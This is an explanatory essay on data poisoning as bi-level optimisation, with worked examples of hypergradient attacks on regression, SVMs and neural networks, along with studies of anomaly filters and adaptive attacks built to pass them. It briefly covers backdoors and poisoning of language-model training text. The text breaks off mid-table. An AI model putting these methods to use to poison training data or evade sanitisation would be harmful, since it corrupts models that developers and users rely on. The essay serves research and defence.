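# Adversarial attacks as bi-level optimisation, and why they are hard to detect

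## The two nested problems, and what it means to detect an attack

Machine-learning systems learn from examples, many of which come from strangers: web pages, sensor readings, user feedback, uploaded files. Data poisoning means adding or altering training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms. Another possible target was PDFRate, an online malware detector that let users dispute its verdicts. Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* that a malicious user could gradually degrade it by submitting wrong corrections.

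The attacker chooses the data, but the choice takes effect only after the victim has trained a model on it. Training is itself an optimisation problem, so the attack is a case of bi-level optimisation, an optimisation problem in which one constraint is that a second variable solves another optimisation problem. The outer problem is choosing the data, and the inner problem is training the victim's model.

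Attacks of this form have often evaded the defences researchers tried against them, and the reason is less obvious than it looks. The nesting itself may hide the attack, the attacker may hide it by adding constraints that the nesting does not require, or the detectors may just be weak. To tell these explanations apart, we need to write out the two problems and specify what a detector can observe.

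### Training, and the attack built on top of it

A model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters, which we collect in a vector $w$. The training data $D$ are pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ of an input and a label, such as an email and the word "spam". A loss function measures how far the model's output on $x_i$ is from $y_i$. The training loss $L(D, w)$ is the sum of these losses over all the pairs, and training means searching for the $w$ that makes it smallest.

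The attacker contributes a set of points $P$, the poison. In symbols the attack is

$$\max_{P \in \Phi} \; A(w^*(P)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^*(P) \in \arg\min_{w} \; L(D \cup P,\, w).$$

The right-hand part is the inner problem. The victim trains on the clean data $D$ together with $P$, and the resulting parameters are $w^*(P)$ ("arg min" means the values of $w$ at which the loss is lowest). On the left, $A$ measures how well those parameters serve the attacker. The set $\Phi$ contains every poison the attacker is able or willing to submit, with limits on, for example, the number of points, the range of their features, or how much each image can be changed. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) uses almost exactly this formula. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues,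 2020) also treats other poisoning methods as rules of thumb for solving it.

Two features of the formula matter for detection. First, the poison affects $A$ only through $w^*$, so the attacker gains nothing from a point that doesn't change the trained parameters. Second, the formula doesn't require the poison to be concealed. An attacker who wants it to pass inspection has to add a detectability constraint to $\Phi$ or $A$, which is a limit or penalty meant to keep the poisoned data from being flagged.

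*Introduction to Bilevel Optimization* (Salas, 2025) traces this two-level structure to the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 modelled two companies selling the same good. The leader knows how the follower will respond to any output it chooses, while the follower takes the leader's output as given. Compared with a market where neither company has this foresight, the leader's profit is an eighth higher and the follower's is more than two fifths lower. In poisoning, the attacker is the leader and the victim is the follower, who usually doesn't suspect that there is an attacker.

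Salas also stresses that the formula leaves a gap when the inner problem has several equally good solutions, because the leader's result then depends on which one the follower picks. An "optimistic" formulation assumes the follower picks the solution that is best for the leader, and a "pessimistic" one assumes the follower picks the worst. This matters in practice for neural networks, because training from different random starting points leads to different parameters, and a poison tuned to one outcome may have little effect under another. The attacker also usually lacks the victim's exact data or model, and so has to solve the inner problem on a surrogate model, a stand-in trained for the purpose, and hope that the poison also works on the victim's model.

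### Three goals

The choice of $A$ determines the kind of attack. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than a hundred papers, gives a separate two-level problem for each of three goals. Let $V$ be a set of clean examples that the attacker holds back to measure results, and let $L(V, w^*)$ be the model's loss on them.

An indiscriminate attack seeks general damage, so the attacker maximises $A = L(V, w^*)$, the model's loss on ordinary inputs. The victim is trying to minimise error on the same kind of data, so the two problems have opposing objectives.

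A targeted attack seeks errors on particular inputs. The attacker collects them in a set $V_t$, gives them the wrong labels the model is supposed to produce, and maximises

$$A = -\,L(V, w^*) - L(V_t, w^*).$$

The second term rewards the planned mistake, and the first rewards good performance everywhere else. In the survey's running example, a street-sign classifier reads one particular stop sign as a speed limit sign and gets nearly all the others right.

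A backdoor attack plants behaviour in a model that appears only when an input contains a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image. It has the same two terms, except that every input in $V_t$ now carries the trigger. The attacker therefore needs to modify inputs at test time as well as the training data.

The first term, $-L(V, w^*)$, builds a kind of concealment into the attacker's goal, because a model that still scores well on clean data passes the test that most developers run. Indiscriminate attacks lack this concealment. NIST notes that they are usually detectable from standard performance metrics such as accuracy, though by then the victim has already paid for the training.

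### The hypergradient

To improve a poison step by step, the attacker needs to know how $A$ changes when the poison changes slightly. This is the hypergradient (or metagradient, in some papers), the gradient of the outer objective taken through the solution of the inner problem. It is difficult to compute because $w^*(P)$ is the result of training and rarely has a formula.

The way round this is to use a property that $w^*$ must have. At the bottom of a smooth loss the slope is zero:

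$$\nabla_w L(P, w^*(P)) = 0,$$

where the clean data, which stay fixed, drop out of the notation. This holds for every poison near the present one, so the left-hand side does not change as $P$ moves, and its derivative with respect to $P$ is zero too. Moving $P$ changes the slope in two ways, directly and by shifting $w^*$, and the two effects have to cancel:

$$M + H\,\frac{dw^*}{dP} = 0.$$

Here $M$ is the matrix of derivatives of the slope $\nabla_w L$ with respect to the poison, and $H = \nabla^2_{ww} L$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the parameters. If $H$ has an inverse, the implicit function theorem guarantees that $w^*$ really is a differentiable function of $P$ in this neighbourhood, and we can solve for its derivative and apply the chain rule:

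$$\frac{dw^*}{dP} = -H^{-1} M, \qquad \nabla_P A = -\,M^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_w A.$$

An analogy with springs explains the inverse. If springs hold the parameters in place, $M$ is the force that a small change to the poison exerts on them, and $H$ is the stiffness of the springs, which comes from all the data together. Displacement is force divided by stiffness, and dividing by a matrix means multiplying by its inverse. The same force therefore moves the parameters much further in directions where the loss is flat than in directions where it curves steeply. The last factor, $\nabla_w A$, shows which displacements the attacker wants.

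The attacker then trains a model on the current poison, computes the hypergradient, moves the poison a small step along it, brings the poison back into $\Phi$ if it has left, and repeats these steps until $A$ stops rising.

This derivation relies on two conditions that neural networks may not meet. *Optimal Stochastic Bilevel Optimization with First-Order Oracles* (2026) guarantees that the inverse exists by assuming that the inner loss curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. This holds for ridge regression but not, in general, for a deep network. The derivation also sets the slope to zero, which requires training to have converged. *Hard to Forget* (2021) makes this assumption explicit when it applies the formula to the features of poisoned points. Muñoz-González and colleagues warn that real training always stops at finite accuracy, and that a loose stopping rule can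 make the hypergradient inaccurate.

Then there is the cost. With $p$ parameters, the Hessian takes memory in proportion to $p^2$ and inverting it takes time in proportion to $p^3$. For a model with a million parameters, small by present standards, that is a table of a trillion numbers. One can avoid building the table. The hypergradient needs only the vector $v = H^{-1}\nabla_w A$, which solves the linear system $Hv = \nabla_w A$, and iterative solvers such as conjugate gradients need only products of $H$ with trial vectors. Each product costs about two ordinary gradient computations:

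$$H z \approx \frac{\nabla_w L(w + hz) - \nabla_w L(w)}{h} \quad \text{for small } h.$$

That helps a good deal, but *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (2026) still identifies this linear system as the main bottleneck. The iterative solvers are also guaranteed to converge only if $H$ has no direction of negative curvature. Attacks on larger models therefore tend to avoid computing the inverse, either by differentiating through the training steps or by matching the gradient of the poison to the gradient the attacker wants.

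### Hard for whom?

Following a gradient uphill leads to a local optimum, a poison that no small change improves. A far better poison may exist elsewhere, but in general no efficient method will find it. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues describe the poisoning problem as strongly NP-hard, which means that, unless P = NP, no algorithm solves every instance in time polynomial in the size of the problem, even when all the numbers in the problem are small.

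Nesting makes even simple optimisation problems hard. Ordinary linear programming, with a linear objective and linear constraints, is easy. *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems* (Sugishita and Carvalho, 2025) proves that putting one linear program inside another makes the problem hard, even when the leader controls only a single number between 0 and 1. In the proof, the follower turns the digits of that number into a long list of yes-or-no choices, so the number can encode a whole logic puzzle. Earlier work cited in the paper showed that even recognising a local optimum is NP-hard in bi-level linear programs. Replacing the linear functions with polynomials makes the problem harder still. *Geometric and computational hardness of bilevel programming* (Bolte, Lê and colleagues, 2024) places that version one level above NP in the standard hierarchy of difficulty.

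So attackers settle for local solutions, which are often enough. A spam filter that fails a quarter of the time is useless, even if some other poison would have made it fail half the time. The hardness results concern the search for the best $P$, not the detection of poison already in the data. A detector receives a finished dataset or model and has to decide whether someone has tampered with it, which may be trivial even when the attacker spent a month computing. If anything, the hardness helps the defender, because it keeps attackers from finding the worst poison that exists. But it also makes defences harder to evaluate, because a developer who tests a defence by running attacks against it learns only how it fares against the poisons those attacks could find.

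### An example by hand

Take a model with one parameter, a line through the origin, $y = wx$. Training minimises half the sum of squared errors, which has an exact solution:

$$w^* = \frac{\sum x_i y_i}{\sum x_i^2}.$$

The clean data are 100 points, all at $(1, 1)$, so $w^* = 1$ and the fit is perfect. The attacker adds one point at $(10, 0)$. The numerator stays at 100, the denominator doubles to 200, and $w^*$ falls to 0.5. One point in 101 has halved the slope, because a point's influence on the fit grows with the square of its $x$ value.

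Which way should the attacker move the label $y$ of that point? The Hessian is $100 \cdot 1^2 + 10^2 = 200$. The slope of the loss contains the term $10(10w - y)$, so its derivative with respect to $y$ is $M = -10$, and

$$\frac{dw^*}{dy} = -\frac{-10}{200} = 0.05.$$

The exact solution, $w^* = (100 + 10y)/200$, agrees. Suppose the attacker wants to maximise the squared error on clean points, $A = (1 - w)^2$. At $w = 0.5$, the derivative of $A$ with respect to $w$ is $-1$, so the hypergradient is $-1 \times 0.05 = -0.05$, and the attacker should lower $y$. At $y = -10$, the slope $w^*$ reaches 0 and the clean error rises from 0.25 to 1. Raising $y$ to 10 would instead reduce the clean error to 0, because the point would then lie on the honest line.

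A defender could check the residuals, the gaps between the labels and the model's predictions. The single poison point at $(10, 0)$ has a residual of 5, compared with 0.5 for each clean point, so a filter that removes the largest residuals would catch it. Following the hypergradient to lower $y$ to $-10$ makes the poison more harmful, but also doubles its residual to 10 and makes it easier to spot. In this example, the nested structure of the attack does not by itself hide the poison.

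With ten copies of the poison point at $(10, 0)$, the slope falls to $100/1100 = 1/11$. The residual, taken here and below as an absolute value, is then $10/11$ on both poison and clean points.

| Poison | Fitted $w$ | Residual, poison | Residual, clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | – | 0 |
| 1 point at (10, 0) | 0.50 | 5.00 | 0.50 |
| 10 points at (10, 0) | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 20 points at (10, 0) | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.95 |
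| 25 points at (2, 0) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 100 points at (1, 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With ten copies, a filter on residuals can no longer separate poison points from clean ones. With twenty, it does harm, because the clean points now have the larger residuals and are removed first. This happens without the attacker adding a detectability constraint, because the filter measures distance from a line that the poison has already pulled towards itself. The inner problem does contribute to concealment here, but only against a detector that uses the victim's own fitted line. Relative to a line fitted to trusted data, with $w = 1$, every poison point has a residual of 10 and every clean point a residual of 0. A filter on $x$ needs no line, and can separate values of 10 from values of 1 however many copies there are.

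The last two rows of the table show how many more points an attacker needs when constraining $x$ to evade the filter. With the label held at 0, halving the slope takes $100/x^2$ points: one at $x = 10$, twenty-five at $x = 2$, and a hundred at $x = 1$. At $x = 1$, the value of $x$ does not reveal the poison points, and the residuals are equal. The labels do fall into two groups, but the groups are the same size, so nobody can tell which is clean without outside information. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues describe the same trade-off in general terms, explaining that detectability constraints make each poison point less effective, so the attacker needs more of them.

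### Where a defender can look

"Undetectable" is an incomplete description until one adds what the detector had in front of it. There are four things a defender might inspect.

The most obvious thing to inspect is a single example, which a person can read or view. Someone doing this would soon notice the point $(10, 0)$, but would miss a clean-label attack, in which each altered example keeps the label a person would give it. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, also consider it impractical to check every sample in datasets as large as those used in deep learning.

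Software can examine the whole dataset for outliers, odd clusters or suspicious word counts. Removing what it finds before training is called data sanitisation. NIST states that this relies on poisoned samples typically differing from regular ones. That premise fails when the attacker has made them similar. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues distinguish detectors that use only the distribution of the data from detectors that use a point's effect on the model. In the example above, the filter on $x$ is the first kind and the filter on residuals is the second, and one can fail when the other does not.

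The trained model is the third thing a defender can inspect. Someone with access to its parameters can search for signs of a backdoor or try to reconstruct the trigger, without seeing any training data. According to the survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), defences at this stage generally need a small set of clean data as well as the parameters. This kind of inspection would not reveal the attack in the one-parameter example, because $w = 0.5$ is an ordinary slope for a line.

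Lastly, a clean test set exposes the poisoned line immediately, because every prediction at $x = 1$ is half the right value, but it does not expose a backdoor unless somebody happens to include the trigger, which only the attacker knows.

Whether a defender can inspect the training data or only the trained model depends on how the model was produced. Cinà and colleagues point out that a customer who outsources training never learns what data the trainer used, and so can inspect only the model and its behaviour. Where a defender looks can determine whether they find the attack. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports that eleven data-level defences, including a word-frequency filter calibrated to flag 5% of clean examples, failed to remove a poison from language-model training text, while audits of the trained model sometimes detected it.

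That 5% is a false positive rate, the share of clean examples that a detector wrongly flags. A detection result means little without one, since a detector that flags everything catches every poisoned example. Even a rate that looks low can be too high. Suppose 100 of 100,000 examples are poisoned and a filter catches all of them at a false positive rate of 5%. It also flags 4,995 clean examples, so 98% of the examples it flags are clean. Losing a twentieth of the data may be tolerable if the filter just deletes what it flags, but the false positives are a serious burden if a person has to review every flagged example and decide whether an attack took place.

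What the attacker knows also matters. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it will face. In the two-level formula, the attacker can write the known filter into $\Phi$, so that only poison that passes the filter is allowed, or into the inner problem, so that $w^*$ is the model the victim gets after filtering. NIST recounts that Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 published defences with adaptive attacks and urged that every new defence be tested against them. Those defences were against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that an already trained model gets them wrong, but the advice applies equally to poisoning. In the hand-worked example, a defender who rejects every point with $x$ above 2 stops the attacks at $x = 10$. An attacker who knows the cut-off can still halve the slope by putting twenty-five points at exactly $x = 2$.

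## Attacks that seek only damage

An attacker who only wants the model to fail, and expects nobody to inspect the data, can let $\Phi$ include everything the data format permits and choose the poison that does the most harm. These attacks are a good test of whether the nesting alone makes an attack hard to detect, because they have no detectability constraint that could explain a failure to find them.

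### One point against a support vector machine

*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) describes an attack on the support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates two classes, labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, with as wide a margin as possible on both sides of the boundary. In the linear case, an SVM computes a score $f(x) = w^\top x + b$ and predicts the class from its sign. Training gives each point $x_i$ a weight $\alpha_i$ between 0 and a cap $C$, and $w$ is the weighted sum $\sum_i \alpha_i y_i x_i$.

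The conditions for an optimal solution tie each weight to the quantity $g_i = y_i f(x_i) - 1$, which measures how far the point lies beyond its margin:

- If $g_i > 0$, the point is safely on its own side and has weight 0.
- If $g_i = 0$, the point is exactly on the margin and its weight can take any value from 0 to $C$.
- If $g_i < 0$, the point is inside the margin or on the wrong side, and its weight is $C$.

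The weights of the two classes must also balance, so that $\sum_i \alpha_i y_i = 0$.

Suppose the attacker adds a point $x_c$ with a fixed label and then nudges it. Weights at 0 or at the cap stay where they are under a small enough nudge. Only the weights of the margin points and the offset $b$ can respond, and they must do so in a way that keeps the margin points on the margin. If $S$ is the set of margin points and $Q_{ij} = y_i y_j x_i^\top x_j$, that requirement reads

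$$Q_{SS}\,d\alpha_S + y_S\,db = -\,\alpha_c\,dQ_{Sc}, \qquad y_S^\top d\alpha_S = 0.$$

There are as many equations as unknowns, so the attacker can solve for the response and track the SVM's solution as the point moves. This is implicit differentiation again, but with a smaller matrix. The experiments below use 100 training images of 784 pixels each, so the matrix has at most about a hundred rows, compared with 785 for the full set of parameters.

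The equations hold only while every point keeps its place in the list above. Biggio and colleagues therefore moved the attack point by a small fixed step, recomputed the SVM, and repeated this until the loss on 500 validation images stopped rising. They used the sum of $\max(0, -g)$ over those images as the loss, because the number of errors changes in jumps and has no useful slope.

"Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines" reports an attack on classifiers trained to distinguish pairs of digits, such as 7 and 1, from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The attack point began as a copy of a 7 labelled "1". After optimisation, this one image raised the classifier's error from between 2% and 5% to between 15% and 20%. The mislabelled copy did much less damage before optimisation. Optimisation also straightened the bottom of the 7 until it looked somewhat like a 1,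 so a person checking labels might have found the optimised image less suspicious than the original copy.

In a two-dimensional test, Biggio and colleagues drew two classes from round clouds centred at $(-1.5, 0)$ and $(1.5, 0)$, each with variance 0.6, and kept the attack point inside a box from −4 to 4 in both directions. Against a linear SVM, the attack moved the point to a corner of the box. The second coordinate there is more than five standard deviations from the mean of either class, so a program that measures distances might well have flagged the point as unusual.

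Against a linear SVM, the attack point contributes $\alpha_c y_c x_c$ to $w$. Once $\alpha_c$ reaches the cap, the attacker can increase this contribution only by making $x_c$ longer, so without the box the point would have kept moving outward. A radial kernel replaces $x_i^\top x_j$ with a similarity that fades with distance, so a very distant point has almost no effect on the model. Against an SVM with this kernel, the search found a local maximum without needing a box. The tendency to produce outliers therefore comes from the victim's model, and the same nested attack can produce more conspicuous points against one model than against another.

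### Filters that catch the optimised points

Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018), in *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*, studied what happens when a defender filters the data before training. They assumed that the defender can vet a small part of the data by hand. For each class, the defender measures how far genuine examples typically lie from the vetted ones and sets a distance threshold that 99% of genuine examples would fall within. The defender then discards any new example beyond the threshold for its label. The false positive rate is therefore about 1%, provided that the new clean data resemble the vetted data.

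One of the simplest versions worked about as well as any. It measures the distance from each new example to the nearest of just 20 vetted examples. The table gives a linear classifier's classification error with this filter when the attacker adds poison equal to 20% of the training set. Spambase is a collection of emails.

| Data | Poison | Error, clean data | Error, no filter | Error, filtered |
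|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 against 7 | optimised | 3.7% | 39.1% | 7.0% |
| Spambase | optimised | 11.2% | 19.5% | 11.6% |
| Spambase | random label flips | 11.2% | 18.0% | 14.9% |

The filter removes most of the damage from the optimised poison, though on MNIST the error is still nearly twice what it was on clean data. On Spambase, flipping the labels of randomly chosen emails does slightly less harm than the optimised attack when there is no filter, but considerably more when there is one. The flipped emails are real and, on average, lie closer than the optimised poison to genuine examples of their assigned class, so they are harder to detect.

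The filter had two advantages. The vetted data were clean, and the attacker had not designed the poison with this filter in mind. Paudice and colleagues warn that an attacker who can reach the vetted data can poison the filter too. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues, whose attack on regression models includes stealth in its objective, found that at the stealthiest setting most defences left the victim worse off than no defence. The choice of filter also mattered. A method that estimates local density did best on Spambase but worst on the MNIST digits, where its strictest setting left an error of 15.5%, probably because density is hard to estimate across 784 pixels.

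### Does the attacker need the nested problem?

If the optimum is so easy to filter out, finding it may be wasted effort. In *The Hammer and the Nut*, Cinà, Biggio and colleagues (2021) argue that this is often true against linear classifiers. Their method, Beta Poisoning, has no inner problem. The attacker finds where examples of one class are densest and adds points there with the other class's label. No straight boundary can then separate the classes, and fitting both makes the classifier less accurate.

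The search needs neither the victim's training set nor any retraining. To reduce the computation further, the attacker builds each poison point as a weighted sum of a few real examples and adjusts only the weights. Fifteen weights were enough for 784-pixel MNIST images, and thirty for the 3,072-value images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

Cinà and colleagues compared Beta Poisoning with attacks that solve the nested problem, including one by Biggio and colleagues, on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10. Beta Poisoning did comparable damage, and sometimes more when the victim's regularisation (a penalty on large parameters) was weak. It took about 11 seconds to make 100 poison points against an SVM on MNIST, while the nested attack took 123 to 168 seconds. Against logistic regression on CIFAR-10, Beta Poisoning took 9 seconds and the nested attack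 took more than four and a half hours.

This is a serious objection to the idea that nesting explains much about poisoning of linear models, but its scope is limited. The experiments used two or three classes at a time and a few hundred training images, and Cinà and colleagues leave non-linear classifiers to later work.

Their result also shows that poison points can do damage without being far from the clean data. The nested attack sends its points to the edge of the permitted region, while Beta Poisoning puts them among the examples of the opposite class, where a filter that ignores labels and looks for remote points would miss them. Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025), in *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*, noticed that averaging several examples of a class gives something near the class mean, so the poison points cluster there. They built one detector that flags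 points whose nearest neighbours are unusually close, and another that flags points too near the mean of the class they don't belong to. With 20% poison, both found every poisoned example on MNIST and CIFAR-10 without flagging any clean ones.

The scores were perfect because Gulciftci and Gursoy knew the attack and chose the thresholds that gave the best accuracy against it. Lower thresholds missed poison and higher ones flagged clean data. A third detector, which compares the labels of a point's close neighbours with those in a wider circle, also caught all the poison on MNIST, but only 54.5% of what it flagged was poison. With a fifth of the data poisoned, that means it flagged about 21% of the clean data. Gulciftci and Gursoy did not test an attacker who spreads the points out to evade the detectors. Still, a simple distance measurement could detect poison from both a heuristic with no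 nesting, which takes little compute, and an optimisation with full nesting, which takes much more. The heuristic placed its points too far from the others, while the optimisation placed its points too close together.

### Gradient Cancelling

Neural networks proved harder to damage than linear classifiers. Before 2023, one of the strongest attacks lowered a network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only 5.5 percentage points when the attacker added poison equal to 3% of the training data. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) improved on this in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* with Gradient Cancelling, an attack in which the attacker chooses the solution to the inner problem in advance.

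The attacker starts with a network trained on clean data and changes its parameters directly, within a limited distance, until it performs badly. Call the result $w_{\text{bad}}$. The attacker then looks for poison that would make training want to stay at $w_{\text{bad}}$, which means that the slope there has to be zero:

$$\nabla_w L(D, w_{\text{bad}}) + \nabla_w L(P, w_{\text{bad}}) = 0.$$

At $w_{\text{bad}}$, the gradient from the clean data would move the parameters away, so the gradient from the poison has to cancel it. Since $w_{\text{bad}}$ is fixed, the search for poison involves no training. But a zero total gradient doesn't guarantee that the victim's training will end at $w_{\text{bad}}$, because a network's loss has many points where the gradient is zero.

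The number of poison points needed for this depends on how strongly each one can pull. In logistic regression, a point's pull along $w_{\text{bad}}$ is $-t/(1+e^t)$, where $t$ is its label times its score, and this never falls below about −0.28. If the clean data pull the other way with an average strength of $G$, the number of poison points must be at least $G/0.28$ times the number of clean points, however they are designed. Least-squares regression has no such lower bound. In the one-parameter example, a single point at $x = 10$ can move the slope to any value if the attacker can choose its label freely.

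For the CIFAR-10 network, the corresponding estimate was 1.29 poison points for every clean one. With far less poison, only 3%, the attack still lowered accuracy by 13.7 percentage points. It moved the model part of the way towards $w_{\text{bad}}$.

Lu and colleagues also tested a defence called Sever, which finds the direction in which the examples' gradients vary most and removes the examples that stand out along it. With logistic regression on MNIST and 3% poison, accuracy fell by 22.8 points without the defence and 12.8 with it. When they clipped the poison to the range of the clean data, accuracy fell by 11.3 points without Sever and 9.7 with it. Even this loose restriction halved the damage and made most of the remainder survive the defence. They also gave Sever the number of examples to remove, which a real defender would not know.

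### Differentiating through every training step

Gradient Cancelling avoids the nested problem. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) returned to that problem in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* and computed the hypergradient for the model's actual training run. Unlike the implicit formula, their method doesn't require training to converge or the Hessian to be inverted.

Training consists of $T$ small updates, $w_{t+1} = h_t(w_t, P)$, each of which takes the current parameters and some data and returns slightly better parameters. The poison can influence the outcome at every step. To add up these influences, the attacker works backwards from the end. Let $a_t$ be the sensitivity of the attacker's objective to a small change in $w_t$. At the end of training, $a_T$ is simply $\nabla_w A$. Each earlier sensitivity follows from the next one by the chain rule:

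$$a_t = a_{t+1}\,\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial w_t}, \qquad \nabla_P A = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} a_{t+1}\,\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial P}.$$

The one-parameter example shows how this works. There are 100 clean points at $(1, 1)$ and one poison point at $(10, y)$, with $y = 0$ to begin with. The slope of the training loss is $200w - 100 - 10y$. With a step size of 0.0025, gradient descent becomes

$$w_{t+1} = 0.5\,w_t + 0.25 + 0.025\,y.$$

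The parameter starts at 0 and takes the values 0.25, 0.375 and 0.4375. Suppose the victim stops there, and the attacker wants to maximise $(1 - w_3)^2$. The derivative of this with respect to $w_3$ is $-2(1 - 0.4375) = -1.125$. Each step back multiplies the sensitivity by 0.5, and $y$ enters at every step with a factor of 0.025.

| Step | Sensitivity to $w$ after this step | Contribution of $y$ |
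|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1.125 | −0.0281 |
| 2 | −0.5625 | −0.0141 |
| 1 | −0.2813 | −0.0070 |

The total is −0.0492, which is exact for a victim who stops after three steps. The implicit formula gave −0.05, which is correct for a victim who trains to convergence, and the sum approaches that value as the number of steps grows.

### Why storage was the obstacle

In the example, the factor 0.5 is the same at every step. In a neural network, the corresponding derivative depends on the parameters at that step, so the backward pass needs every $w_t$ again, starting with the last. Saving them all during training is simple but takes a lot of storage. A model with a billion parameters takes about 4 gigabytes per saved state at 32-bit precision, so a thousand steps would fill 4 terabytes. General-purpose differentiation software also saves every intermediate calculation by default, which takes far more.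 Engstrom and colleagues estimate that this would take terabytes even for a toy network trained on MNIST.

One alternative is to run training in reverse and recover each state from the one after it. This avoids storing anything on disk, but many ordinary training algorithms aren't reversible, and rounding errors build up in those that are.

Their own algorithm, REPLAY, saves a few states and recomputes the rest. Suppose training takes 1,024 steps. The attacker divides these into 32 segments of 32 steps, runs the training once and saves the state at the start of each segment. The attacker then reruns the last segment from its saved start, keeping every state, differentiates backwards through it, deletes those states and moves on to the segment before. For longer runs, the attacker can divide each segment in the same way. With $k$ segments at each level, REPLAY stores at most about $k \log_k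 T$ states and takes the equivalent of $1 + \log_k T$ training runs. For $T = 1{,}024$, that is 64 states and three runs with $k = 32$, or 20 states and eleven runs with $k = 2$.

The result is exact as long as each rerun reproduces the original, so the attacker has to fix the data order and all other randomness. Each training step already contains a gradient computation, and differentiating through it takes two to three times as much compute as the gradient itself. Even so, the method works for models with billions of parameters, which earlier exact methods could not handle.

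### Making training metasmooth

An exact gradient may still be useless. When Engstrom and colleagues applied REPLAY to standard training routines, the gradients were often infinite and rarely helped. A gradient describes how the final loss responds to a tiny change in the data. If the loss is a jagged function of the data, the slope may reverse a little further on, so a larger step along the gradient may not change the loss as predicted.

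They therefore measured how jagged each training routine was. They trained one model on the original data, a second on data moved a short distance in a random direction, and a third on data moved twice as far. For each parameter, they checked whether the second move pushed it the same way as the first. They then averaged the agreement across parameters, giving more weight to those that moved most. The result runs from −1 to 1, and they call a routine with high agreement "metasmooth".

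Standard routines scored poorly. Three changes improved the score: widening the network, scaling down its final output, and placing batch normalisation (a rescaling of the signals inside the network) before each non-linear function instead of after it. The smoothest routines were almost as accurate as the best ones, and gradient steps on them raised the victim's loss much more reliably.

The victim decides how to train, however, so for the attacker the smoothed network is only a surrogate model.

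### A thousand altered photographs

For the poisoning experiment, Engstrom and colleagues split CIFAR-10 into 40,000 training images, 10,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing. The attacker could alter 1,000 of the training images, or 2.5%. The poison started as those images, unaltered. In each round, the attacker trained a new network from scratch on freshly shuffled data, computed the gradient of the validation loss with respect to the poison, and moved each value a small step in the direction that increased the loss. Because the starting parameters and data order changed each round, the poison could not depend on one particular training run.

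Altering one training image in forty reduced accuracy on the test images from 92% to 78%. A single-layer network trained on the clean data reaches 83%, so the attack more than cancelled the benefit of the deeper network. The same poison reduced the accuracy of a standard, unsmoothed network from 92.8% to 82.6%, so about 70% of the damage carried over to a training routine that the attacker had not optimised against.

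In the same setting, Gradient Cancelling lowered the victim's accuracy by less than one point, although Lu and colleagues had reported a drop of 13.7 points. Engstrom and colleagues attribute the difference to their requirement that every poisoned image be valid, with pixel values between 0 and 1. If they are right, most of the earlier attack's effect on CIFAR-10 came from values that no image file could contain, and checking the minimum and maximum would have exposed it. The comparison may still favour the newer attack somewhat, because metagradient descent could change the labels as well as the pixels, while Lu and colleagues had optimised only the images in their own experiments.

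The attack had almost no restrictions beyond valid pixel values. An altered photograph didn't have to look natural, and its label didn't have to match what it showed. The label could be any set of probabilities over the ten classes, and a fractional label would stand out immediately in a dataset where every unaltered image has exactly one class. Engstrom and colleagues tested no detector, and nobody seems to have published a test of one on these poisons since. A follow-up, *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025), used the method to design training examples that help an auditor measure how much a model reveals about its training data.

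The experiment shows that solving the nested problem well can make a small amount of poison far more damaging to a deep network, but it gives no evidence that the poison is hard to find. Paudice and colleagues' results are some reason to expect a filter to work here, since nothing kept the altered images close to the real ones. But the filter would still need to be tested on this attack, because their results were for linear classifiers, where extreme points help the attacker, and because distance in pixel values is a poor guide to whether a photograph is unusual.

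Even without a filter, a developer who got 78% accuracy on CIFAR-10 from a network that usually reaches 92% would look for the cause. With newly collected data and no earlier results to compare against, 78% might look like the best the data allow.

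## Poisoned points placed to pass anomaly filters

Paudice and colleagues tested their filter on poisoned points not designed to pass it. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, gave the attacker the filters in advance. Their three attacks on linear classifiers were each designed to pass five common filters, and raised the error of a spam classifier from 3% to 24% by adding 3% poisoned data.

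The defender in these experiments has no vetted data and must fit a filter to a mixture of clean and poisoned examples. The defender then discards the most anomalous 5% of each class and trains on the rest. This would remove all the poison if the classes were equally large, the attacker split the poison evenly between them, and the filter ranked the poisoned points as the most anomalous. The attacker knows the clean training data, the test set, the training procedure and all five filters, but not which one the defender will use. Koh and colleagues therefore ran each filter separately and judged an attack by the lowest error it caused under any of them.

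### Five filters as five constraints

Each filter gives a point $(x, y)$ an anomaly score $s(x, y)$ and keeps the point if the score is below a threshold $\tau_y$ for its class. In the table, $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the two class means, which the defender computes from the mixed data.

| Filter | Score | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | $\lVert x - \mu_y \rVert$ | Distance from the mean of the point's class |
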